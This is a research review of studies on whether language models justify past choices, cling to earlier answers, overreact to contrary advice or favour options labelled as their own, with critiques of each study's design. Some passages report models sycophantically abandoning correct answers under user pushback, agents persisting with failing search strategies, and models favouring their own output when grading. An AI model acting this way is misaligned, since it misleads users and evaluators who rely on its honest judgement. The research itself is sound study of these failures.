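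Naming a study in the prompt can affect a model's choices even when the scenario is invented. People tend to take a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains and to gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. In gpt-oss-120B, this difference was about 2 percentage points when the prompt did not name the study. When the prompt named it, the difference was 62 points on the textbook scenario and 79 on an invented one. The model can't have been repeating a remembered figure for the invented scenario, but it may have learned the general pattern of such experiments and applied it to new details. Each version used only one scenario, so the gap between 62 and 79 may not mean much.

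Bose did not test cognitive dissonance, and four of the five completed experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, so they provide only weak evidence about the GPT-4o study. Lehr and colleagues' prompts mentioned a future study but not dissonance, so they were closer to Bose's unnamed condition. If GPT-4o responds to names as gpt-oss-120B does, re-enactment becomes a less likely explanation for its behaviour. That assumption is very uncertain because the models are different, and an offer of free choice is itself a distinctive part of a dissonance experiment. Repeating the GPT-4o study with a correct name, a wrong name and no name would test this better.

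Some studies labelled as dissonance research are less relevant. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave three models hypothetical scenarios and had a fourth model score the replies for contradictions and elaborate justifications. The fourth model classed between 60% and 86% of each model's replies as low in dissonance. The researchers did not get a model to act and then measure whether its attitude had changed.

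### Past investments

Bose's experiment closest to self-justification concerned sunk costs, meaning money or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. People often continue a failing project because they have invested in it, perhaps to avoid admitting that the investment was a mistake. In the human studies Bose used for comparison, a past investment raised the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, it did not change the rate at all in nine of twelve conditions and changed it by at most 1.9 points in the other three.

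Naming the study did not produce the effect either. People who write about sunk costs usually call the human behaviour a fallacy, so a model may have learned to avoid it. A simpler explanation is that the prompts made the right answer obvious, because they described continuing as unpromising and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. A sunk cost might still influence the same model if it had to work out for itself whether to stop.

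Self-justification requires that the decision was one's own, while a sunk cost can come from someone else's decision. Barry Staw's classic investment experiment separated the two, and people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had $20 million to divide between two divisions. The model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million when it had made the original investment itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. This difference was small and in the opposite direction from the one Staw found in people.

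The same model behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues gave it a life story. They cast it as a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The study had no comparison group without the story, and the character's stock options were tied to the division, so supporting it was partly in the character's financial interest. The result is therefore better evidence that the model was playing a part than that it was defending a past choice.

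They also report that two instances of the model, deliberating as equals, backed the failing division in 99.2% of runs. However, the average shares they give for the two groups in that study, 46% and 99%, cannot produce their overall average of 49%, so it would be unwise to rely on that result until someone has checked it.

Longer tasks provide better evidence that some models persist too long. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players filled nets by accepting animals they were offered, and they could switch goals during the game. People stuck with their current goal after it had stopped being the best one, and GPT-5 stuck with it even longer. When GPT-5 switched, it chose the best alternative as efficiently as people did, so a general inability to compare options does not explain its persistence.

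*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) also bears on why models persist. The researchers gave search agents, which look things up over many steps, a ready-made record of searches that had led nowhere. Compared with a neutral record, this could make an agent less likely to change strategy, beyond any effect of the record's length, though one model showed almost no change. The researchers detected no difference in any model when they described the dead-end work as someone else's, and Qwen's estimated persistence was higher in that case. So models can persist with a failing approach, but this looks more like continuing whatever is in the context window than justifying their own decisions.

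### Simulated people with a theory in the prompt

In April 2026, Matyas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked whether the theories of Festinger, Aronson and Bem would reproduce the classic results if written out as procedures. They used Gemma 2 to simulate people, each with a name, a personality and childhood memories. For every two minutes of simulated time, a program prompted the model with a series of questions about the character, added the answers to the prompt, and then had the model generate what the character would do next.

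The questions depended on the theory. Those based on Festinger's covered any conflict between the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, while those based on Aronson's covered only conflicts with her view of herself as moral or competent. Those based on Bem's left out conflict and covered what the character's actions revealed about the kind of person she was, the kind of situation she was in, and what such a person would do there.

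In Festinger's version of the boring task, the program writes into Priya's memory that she has agreed to help a stressed experimenter. For five dollars, she will tell the next participant, Bob, that the peg-turning was enjoyable. The program then prompts Gemma 2 for Priya's attitudes. The output describes her as finding the pegs boring, sympathising with the experimenter and thinking five dollars is too little. Her listed beliefs include that she should cooperate with people in authority.

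The program then prompts the model to check whether any of this conflicts. According to the model's output, Priya's boredom conflicts with her agreement to tell Bob she had enjoyed the task, and accepting the money conflicts with her view that it is too little. The output lists three ways to resolve the conflicts: she could decide that five dollars is fair, decide that helping matters more than money, or exaggerate how much she enjoyed herself. The prompt for choosing between them includes a statement that people tend to rationalise past actions instead of admitting they were wrong. The model picks the first option, and the program stores the thought that five dollars is reasonable for a quick favour, which changes Priya's view of the payment but not of the peg task.

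Across 50 simulations per condition, though, the characters' ratings of the task followed the 1959 pattern. The scale again ran from −5 to +5, and the researchers raised the original payments of $1 and $20 to $5 and $200.

| Participants | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger's theory | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson's theory | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
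| Bem's theory | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| No theory | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

The researchers made many manual adjustments to get this result. In early runs, characters often treated the peg-turning as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers added a memory of finding it tedious. Characters also helped the stressed experimenter out of kindness, whatever the pay, so the researchers repeatedly told them how small or generous the payment was. In the simulation of Brehm's product-rating experiment, characters worried about surveillance and criticised capitalism until the experimenter explained that "desirability" meant how useful a product was overall. They also distrusted the companies behind the study and the experimenter's motives, so the researchers added a memory of having no ethical concerns about taking part.

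A simulation built in this way cannot show that Gemma 2 has a tendency towards dissonance. The prompt for Festinger's version instructs the model not to count something as a conflict if a significant external reward compelled it. The script separately tells the character that $5 is very little or that $200 is very generous. Together, these instructions nearly dictate that only the badly paid characters should feel dissonance. Matyas and colleagues attribute the effects to the structure of the simulation, not to the model. The results also don't help to choose between the three theories, since all of them succeeded.

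The simulations show that a program can produce self-justification in a model that would not otherwise display it, by repeatedly prompting the model to reconcile a character's actions with her beliefs and saving the answers. An AI agent that keeps written reflections on its own past actions could conceivably develop the same pattern, even if nobody intended it.

### The model without a theory

The researchers report no attitude change in the plain characters, whose prompts contained no theory. In one experiment, the experimenter told participants that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, left them to wait, and then let them choose to measure it instead. Between 60% and 86% of the theory-driven characters still ate the worm, but none of the plain ones did. After a difficult choice between two products, the plain characters' rating of the chosen one rose by 0.20 points, which could easily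 be chance, compared with 1.18 to 1.55 points for the theory-driven characters.

In the boring task, however, the plain characters' ratings did shift. Those who had agreed to call the task enjoyable rated it at 1.15 or 1.33, while those who had merely agreed to talk to Bob about it rated it at 0.40. Both differences are at least four times their standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But payment did not have the effect that dissonance theory predicts, since the well-paid characters liked the task at least as much as the badly paid ones. Either the money itself or the promise to praise the task, which was now in the context window, could have raised the ratings. The result somewhat resembles that of the 39-laboratory replication, in which students moved towards the position they had argued for whether or not they had felt free to refuse.

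The missing payment effect is also some evidence against re-enactment. The boring-task experiment is one of the best known in psychology. The simulation copied its pegs, its lie and its rating questions, and the instructions included a statement that the model was taking part in a social science experiment. Gemma 2 still did not produce the payment effect, just as gpt-oss-120B did not conform when given Asch's lines without the name.

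Results from this one model, a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion weights, are weak evidence about other models. Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024), in *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, found that Gemma 2 was good at avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy, so it may be less prone than other models to this family of effects. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that models' responses on preference tasks become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced. The same peg-turning script could therefore give a different result on a current model.

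## Sticking with an earlier answer

There is no correct rating of Vladimir Putin, so it is hard to say how far GPT-4o's rating should have moved after it wrote an essay about him. With factual questions, researchers can calculate how confident a model should be after it receives new evidence and compare that with its actual confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a July 2025 preprint. They found that models became too confident in an earlier answer when it was visible in the context window, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

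### One question asked twice

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Kumaran and colleagues gave it the name of a city and two possible latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude, which kept the questions hard enough that the model got only about three-quarters right.

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the model's confidence from its scores for "a" and "b" at the point where the answer would come, rather than asking the model how sure it was. Probabilities computed directly from these scores overstate how often Gemma is right, so the researchers first divided the scores by 3.3, the number that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. If the score for "b"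 is 6.6 higher than the score for "a", the unadjusted probability of "b" is 99.9% and the adjusted probability is 88%.

The researchers then asked for a final answer in a second prompt, which repeated the question. This prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the trials and "xx" in its place in the other half. It also described advice from another model, which the researchers had invented. They presented this model as trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Its advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or gave no opinion. The researchers tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of answer visibility, advice and stated accuracy.

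This design avoids the flaw that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's experiment. Gemma initially favoured its first answer just as strongly in trials where the researchers later showed it that answer as in trials where they didn't, so any difference between the two kinds of trial must come from showing the answer.

Gemma changed its earlier answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It changed visible answers only after contrary advice. Such advice changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. When the adviser said nothing, Gemma still changed about 12% of hidden answers, judging from the averages. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

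Three other models also stuck more closely to visible answers. The percentages below show how often each model changed its answer after contrary advice.

| Model | Answer hidden | Answer visible | Rise in confidence when visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

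The OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, answered a harder version with closer latitudes. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering, OpenAI did not make the scores available. (The researchers also tried a small DeepSeek model, but it changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it than after advice that didn't, so they took it no further.)

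GPT-4o changed its answer after contrary advice almost as often when it could see that answer as when the answer was hidden. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. But the hidden trials may exaggerate the effect of visibility. Replacing an answer with "xx" should leave confidence unchanged, as it did in Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer fell by 0.15 when that answer was hidden and rose by 0.14 when it was visible, so about half of the difference in confidence came from the drop in the hidden trials. Perhaps being told "Your original answer has been replaced by xx" makes a model less confident.

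### Too much weight on contrary advice

Suppose a model is 80% confident in "b", and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says "a". The probability that "b" is correct and the adviser is wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. The probability that "a" is correct and the adviser is right is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model should therefore keep its answer but lower its confidence to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. By the same calculation, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

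When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far, on average, as it should have under this calculation. In the example, the model's confidence in "b" starts at 0.80 and should fall by 0.17. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 0.37, and the model would switch to "a". Advice that agreed with the first answer moved Gemma's confidence by about the right amount, 1.10 times as far as it should have.

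Gemma followed advice too readily, even when the advice was no better than a coin toss. If the adviser was right 50% of the time, Gemma switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. That threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%. The correct thresholds are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70.

This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. Two models trained on the same data would probably get many of the same questions wrong, but in the example that would make the overreaction worse. If both were wrong with probability 0.11, instead of the 0.06 expected from unrelated mistakes, the probability that only the adviser is wrong would be 0.19 and the probability that only the model is wrong would be 0.09, so confidence should fall only to 0.68.

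Kumaran and colleagues suggest the overreaction may come from training on human feedback, which can teach models to defer to whoever they are talking to. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because a deferential model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it. Models may also take disagreement, together with the reminder "You can change your original answer if you want", as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Giving a model the same advice before it has answered would help test this.

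The two errors can offset each other. Compared with the ideal, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and it received contrary advice, and 0.21 too high when the answer was visible and it received no advice. With both a visible answer and contrary advice, its confidence was only 0.09 too high, and the larger Gemma model's average error was just 0.007. Someone who tested only this last condition might conclude that the larger model weighs evidence well. GPT-4o reacted so strongly to contrary advice that its confidence was still 0.25 too low when its answer was visible.

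Newer models can also overreact to pushback. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 correctly names Mars as the Red Planet, then changes its answer to Venus when the user says most people disagree. In another example, GPT-5.1 drops a correct answer after simple questioning. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

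### Copying, context and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a visible answer has an effect simply because the model copies it. They asked the model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question easy enough for it to get right every time. In some trials they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly.

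This doesn't rule out that the model copies earlier answers only when it is unsure, just as a student who would never copy a wrong answer to an easy sum might still copy one about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The model also kept about a quarter of the planted answers, even though it could easily have worked out that they were wrong. Planting wrong answers to city questions would be a more relevant test, because the model would be uncertain about those.

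Kumaran and colleagues also considered whether models might favour information in the context window over knowledge stored in their weights. In the city task, the first answer is in the context window but the latitudes are not. They therefore invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put their latitudes in the prompt. The model answered 76.0% of questions correctly, about the same as with real cities. It still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

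The gap of 16.0 percentage points is a little smaller than the 19.4 points for real cities. The researchers say in their main text that the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two tasks, but in a figure caption they call it significantly smaller for invented cities. Either way, most of the effect remained when the context window contained all the information the model needed.

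In the third control, the researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size. The model then changed a visible answer 33.2% of the time and a hidden one 31.3% of the time, a difference that was not significant. The answer still appeared earlier in the conversation, and only its stated source had changed.

This is the closest result in the study to self-justification, but in the new prompt the researchers also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown. They made no such comment about the model's own answer in the main experiment. The model may have relied less on the answer because of that warning, not because the answer came from another model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to describe both sources as equally accurate. Other experiments have tested the effect of authorship by attributing to models positions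 they never took.

### When a visible answer deserves trust

A model is sometimes right to keep an earlier answer. Suppose a reasoning model works out step by step that 83 × 91 is 7,553, and the system then removes the working from the conversation but leaves the result. If the model now has to answer without working, it should trust the visible answer, because that is more reliable than anything it could produce on the spot. A test that counted this as bias would penalise good judgement.

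Gemma's answers to the city questions are different because it produced each one immediately, without any working, and had the same weights and the same question when asked again. Its earlier "b" therefore added very little information that Gemma could not recompute. It was still of some use, because small changes in a prompt can change an answer, and two slightly noisy attempts are better than one.

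But even on generous assumptions, this can't justify the rise in Gemma's confidence. Suppose Gemma treats its first answer as advice from a separate model that is also right 75% of the time. If it starts out 75% confident, its confidence should rise to 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.90. That is an increase of 0.15, but Gemma's average increase without advice was 0.21. Gemma gave its earlier answer more weight than it should have given to the independent opinion of an equally good model.

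The o1-preview result is harder to interpret. This model reasons before it answers, so its first answer might have drawn on useful reasoning. But it could also reason again the second time, and reasoning probably adds little to recalling a latitude. Without confidence scores, we can't tell whether o1-preview gave too much weight to its earlier answers or about the right amount.

People also use their own choices as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first judged which side of a line a field of moving dots was drifting towards, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates shifted towards the side they had picked. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop tracking how likely the alternatives were, which saves effort. Another is that they use the choice as a substitute for the evidence behind it. This is sensible for a person who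 has forgotten the evidence, but less so for a model that can still read everything it based its answer on.

A model may also repeat an earlier answer without being influenced by it. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked two Qwen models for immediate answers, then had them solve the same questions with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the models reached the same wrong answer with reasoning between 26% and 62% of the time. The rate was highest on MuSR, a set of long story problems such as murder mysteries, and lowest on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Chance could account for some of that difference, because MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options and MuSR questions have only a few.

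Shen and Yao did not compare how often models repeat an answer when they can see it and when it is hidden, so these figures don't measure attachment to an earlier choice. A model can make the same mistake twice without seeing its first answer, because the same weights produce both. A high rate of repeated answers is therefore weak evidence of self-justification unless researchers also know how often the model would repeat them with the first answer hidden.

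Shen and Yao also interrupted the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, partway through its reasoning and recorded the answer it favoured at that point. When that answer differed from its final one, they asked the model to choose between the two, without saying which was which. It picked the final answer more than 95% of the time. On MuSR questions where the earlier answer was right and the final one wrong, it never picked the earlier one. Shen and Yao interpret this as a preference for answers that come from longer reasoning. But since the answers were unlabelled, the model may have solved the problem again and reached the same conclusion.

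### Praising the chosen option

People stick with their answers, and they also remember and describe the option they chose as better than it was. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for both effects in language models.

The memory test was adapted from Henkel and Mather's experiment. Seventeen models chose between pairs of options, each with ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound", and then had to say which option each feature belonged to. Although the descriptions were still in the context window, most models matched good features to the right option more accurately when that was the option they had chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family.

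OpenAI's GPT models tended to assign bad features to the chosen option as well. This doesn't look much like self-justification, because someone defending a choice would not give it extra faults. A general tendency to answer "chosen" when unsure would explain both results.

In the second test, which did not depend on memory, a model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. An evaluating model was then told which candidate had won and discussed the neutral features, and GPT-4o scored how favourable each discussion was, from −5 to +5. A neutral feature can sound good or bad. Someone might call an ambiguous ending thought-provoking in a film they chose but unsatisfying in one they rejected. Most of the 19 models described neutral features more favourably when they belonged to the chosen candidate. So did 284 university-educated people, whose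 descriptions averaged 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the one they had rejected.

Zhuang and colleagues assigned the features at random, so neither candidate was better on average, but this didn't solve Chen and Risen's problem. A model biased towards a supposedly neutral feature, such as a preference for working alone, is more likely both to choose the candidate who has it and to describe that feature favourably. They could have ruled this out by tossing a coin to decide which candidate to describe as chosen.

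They tested whether it mattered who had chosen. Changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" raised the average score for the chosen option from 2.30 to 3.50 and lowered the score for the rejected one from −1.6 to −2.3. A bias towards one's own choices would produce both changes. But this is weak evidence that ownership matters, because the standard error they give for the 2.30 is 2.09, which is larger than the increase, and they report no direct test of the difference between the two wordings.

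### Training the bias away

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on 2,500 examples. In 2,000 of these, a program randomly marked one of two options as chosen, and the model assessed features of both after being told to ignore the choice. In the other 500, the model compared options and then identified which features belonged to which, with some made-up features mixed in. The model being trained wrote the answers to the assessment questions itself, so the training largely taught it to do by default what it already did when told to be objective.

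The table shows the gap between the average scores for chosen and rejected options on the test with neutral features. The last column is for the original models, with no extra training, when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.30 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 5.30 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
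| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.37 | 0.28 | −0.01 |

Fine-tuning reduced this gap by an average of 94.3% and lowered scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by about one percentage point. But the step-by-step prompt worked at least as well for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, so training may be unnecessary for models that are already good at reasoning. The test also resembled the training examples, and Zhuang and colleagues did not check whether the fine-tuned models were more willing to change a wrong answer.

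They report an average reduction of 81.5% on the memory test, but this figure is partly misleading, because the training seems to have removed the bias in two models by removing most of their ability to do the task. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 correctly placed 87% of the good features of chosen options and 81% of those of rejected options. Afterwards it placed about 50% of each correctly. Qwen3's scores fell from 86% and 79% to 51% and 49%. A model that had forgotten the features and guessed at random between "chosen" and "not chosen" would get about these scores, and it would look unbiased because it was equally inaccurate on both.

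GPT-4o-mini correctly placed 66% of the good features of chosen options but only 34% of those of rejected options. These scores average 50%, as they would if the model ignored the descriptions and answered "chosen" two-thirds of the time. Fine-tuning changed the scores to 47% and 53%, so the model may still have been guessing, but more evenly. The results on neutral features are better evidence that the method works.

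### Reasoning and new evidence

Reasoning may help a model revise a conclusion when new facts arrive, though the evidence is indirect. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested models on rules with exceptions. For example, if birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. They replaced the names of real things with invented words such as "Kitylu" so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. They revealed facts one at a time and asked after each whether the conclusion still held.

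The researchers compared a model's accuracy when a new fact supported a conclusion the model had just endorsed with its accuracy when the new fact defeated that conclusion. Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when the fact supported the conclusion. Some models correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but continued to endorse it.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't. Their measure can't distinguish it from simpler failures. After a supporting fact, the model only has to repeat "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would have a gap of 100 points even if its earlier answers had no effect on it. The researchers also did not hide the earlier answers from the model, so it is unclear how much of the gap those answers caused. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with reasoning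 than without it, but that comparison covers all the test questions, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the model more likely to drop a defeated conclusion.

If reasoning did have that effect, it would not conflict with Shen and Yao's finding that reasoning often repeats an initial mistake. Qwen3-32B received new facts that bore on its answer, and reasoning can help a model apply such evidence. Shen and Yao's models had only the original question to reason about, and reasoning could not supply facts they had never learned.

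An agent that gathers its own evidence may never find the fact that would correct it. In one experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, models searched a small collection of documents, sometimes after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points and made its searches 41 points less likely to find any document that supported the correct answer. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found such documents about as often as before, but their accuracy still fell by about 21 points. The accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 5 did not fall.

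This experiment shows that an early answer can affect which evidence a model finds, as well as how much weight it gives that evidence. The wrong answer came from a user, so the experiment does not show what effect a model's own earlier answer would have. Kumaran and colleagues supplied the advice themselves, so they could measure only how much weight a model gave it.

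## Whether it matters that the earlier answer is the model's own

Gemma's tendency to keep its earlier answers disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed those answers to another model, yet GPT-4o's evaluation of Putin shifted even when a user supplied the essay. These results seem to conflict on whether ownership matters, but they are easier to compare once we separate three meanings of "own".

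Chat software marks each part of a conversation as the user's turn or the model's turn. A text can count as a model's own because the model generated it, because it appears in the model's turn, or because the prompt labels it as the model's. In an ordinary conversation, the model generates the text that appears in its turns, but an experimenter can separate authorship from placement. The experimenter can paste a student's essay into the model's turn, or copy an answer the model did write into a new conversation as an unsigned document from the user. The experimenter can also write a prompt that falsely attributes an answer to the model, much as Henkel and Mather falsely reminded people of choices they had not made.

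### Planting an earlier answer

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested the effect of the label by itself. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a scarce hospital bed should go to a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second), and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each number.

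Suppose a model's most likely answer to a dilemma was 5. In a new prompt, the researchers repeated the dilemma and added, "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." The model had to reply with a number and a sentence or two of justification. If 3 was now more probable than 5, the researchers counted the model as having adopted the planted answer.

They varied the source by replacing "your" with "the user's" or "another AI assistant's". They varied the framing by replacing this "memory" of a past answer with either an instruction to consider and carefully evaluate position 3 or a suggestion that some people find it reasonable. The model had never given the planted answer, and the added sentence always appeared in the user's message, so only the word "your" attributed the answer to the model.

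The table shows the percentage of planted answers that each model adopted. The memory framing uses the same sentence as the "model's own" condition and gave nearly identical results, so it has no column. The last column shows the percentage of adopted answers that the model still favoured after a counter-argument, across all conditions.

| Model | Model's own | User's | Another AI's | Instruction | Suggestion | Kept after counter-argument |
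|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 44.1 | 17.2 | 75.9 | 29.0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 36.3 | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 89.5 | 46.6 | 86 |
| Phi-4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 96.6 | 30.2 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 84.8 | 7.3 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 53.2 | 9.0 | 29 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 28.4 | 28 |
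| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 53.8 | 5.8 | 47 |

Every model adopted an answer more often when the prompt called it the model's own than when the prompt credited it to another AI. No model adopted the user's answers more often than its own, so deference to the user can't be the whole explanation.

This is a little like Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their past behaviour. The researchers asked each model for its best judgement, and being told that it earlier answered 3 gives the model some evidence of what that judgement is. The evidence should be weak, though, because the model can reconsider the dilemma.

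### How much the effect shrinks in newer models

Wang and Koch describe the first three models in the table as older and the other five as newer. The gap in adoption between answers labelled as the model's own and answers credited to another AI was 31 to 74 percentage points in the older models and 5 to 27 points in the newer ones. The largest gap between the model's own answers and the user's was 47 points in the older models and 28 in the newer ones.

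This fall occurs partly because the newer models rarely adopted an earlier answer, whatever its source, but the label still made a difference relative to that low rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted answers nearly three times as often when they were supposedly its own as when they came from another AI. The label multiplied the odds of adoption by about four in both Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, although the gap in percentage points was smaller in Qwen-3.7-Max.

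"Newer" is also imprecise. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from late 2025, around the same time as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's training method may matter more than its age.

The test may not have been equally hard for every model either. According to the notes on the prompts, the researchers planted only answers to which the model had initially given a probability above 0.0001. GPT-4o's 870 trials average about two planted answers per dilemma in each condition. GPT-5.4's 2,808 trials are exactly enough to cover all six alternatives in every dilemma, so they seem to include answers to which GPT-5.4 had given almost no probability. Such answers should be harder to plant. But this is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two groups. DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested on more than five planted answers per dilemma and adopted 80% of those labelled as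 its own, while Phi-4 was tested on fewer than three and adopted 18%.

The newer models were not hard to move in general. GPT-5.4 adopted 85% of the positions that the prompt merely told it to consider, compared with 13% of the answers it had supposedly given before. All five newer models responded more to the instruction than to the claim about their past, the reverse of the order in the older three. (Some of them may have read "evaluate position 3" as a request to begin their reply with a 3.)

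### Whether a planted answer lasts

In a follow-up prompt, Wang and Koch argued for the model's original answer. Seven of the eight models then kept between 26% and 47% of the planted answers they had adopted, while Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The credited source of the planted answers made little difference at this stage. GPT-4o kept about 24% of its adopted answers whether the prompt had credited them to the model, the user or another AI, and the researchers found no significant differences in the other models that had adopted enough answers to test.

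They interpret this as a commitment effect, in which a model defends a position because it adopted it a round earlier. The design doesn't support that interpretation very well. The follow-up was a separate call that repeated the dilemma and the planted answer but left out the model's first reply, including its justification. The model's second answer could therefore depend on the planted answer, but not on a commitment it had made in its first reply.

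It is also unclear what the follow-up prompt said about the source. According to the method section, it repeated the sentence from the first stage, but according to the notes on the prompts, this stage was identical for every source. If every follow-up referred to "your previous answer", the source could hardly have affected which answers the model kept, except by affecting which ones it adopted in the first place. A better test would keep the model's first reply in the conversation for half the trials and remove it for the other half.

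### The word "your"

The sentence that planted a memory contained both "your" and "Note that", and the latter might sound like a request to stay consistent. Wang and Koch separated the effects of the two on 20 dilemmas with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max. Some prompts had both, some had only one, and some had neither and described the planted answer as "an earlier response to this question".

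With the four models combined, adding "your" to the neutral sentence raised adoption and removing it from the full sentence lowered adoption (p < .001 for both). Removing "Note that" made no significant difference (p = .21). The researchers concluded that the ownership effect depends on the word "your".

Qwen-3.7-Max fits that conclusion best. It adopted 10.0% of planted answers with neither phrase, 35.8% with "your" alone and 32.5% with both. The two GPT-5.4 models responded little to either phrase. GPT-4o adopted 10.8% with neither, 13.3% with "Note that" alone, 24.2% with "your" alone and 80.6% with both, which suggests that "Note that" has a large effect when "your" is also present. This effect barely showed in the combined test because GPT-4o contributed only 31 trials with both phrases, against 120 from each of the other models.

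Those 31 trials came from the main experiment, so they probably used only answers that GPT-4o had found somewhat plausible. The trials with reworded sentences seem to have used all six alternatives. If so, GPT-4o's 80.6% is not directly comparable with its other three figures, and the safest estimate of the effect of "your" in that model is the rise from 10.8% to 24.2%.

The neutral sentence also helps distinguish favouring one's own answer from discounting someone else's. GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max adopted unattributed answers about as often as answers from another AI, so calling an answer "your" must have raised adoption. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 23.3% of unattributed answers, 19.2% of answers that were supposedly its own and only 7.5% of another AI's. It apparently discounted other AIs' answers rather than favouring its own.

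### Favouring one's own text or recognising better text

Developers often use language models to grade other models' output, because this is much cheaper than paying people. A model acting as a judge shows self-preference if it scores its own output higher than it deserves, relative to other models' output. Self-preference is hard to establish, since a strong model may give its own answers high marks because they are good.

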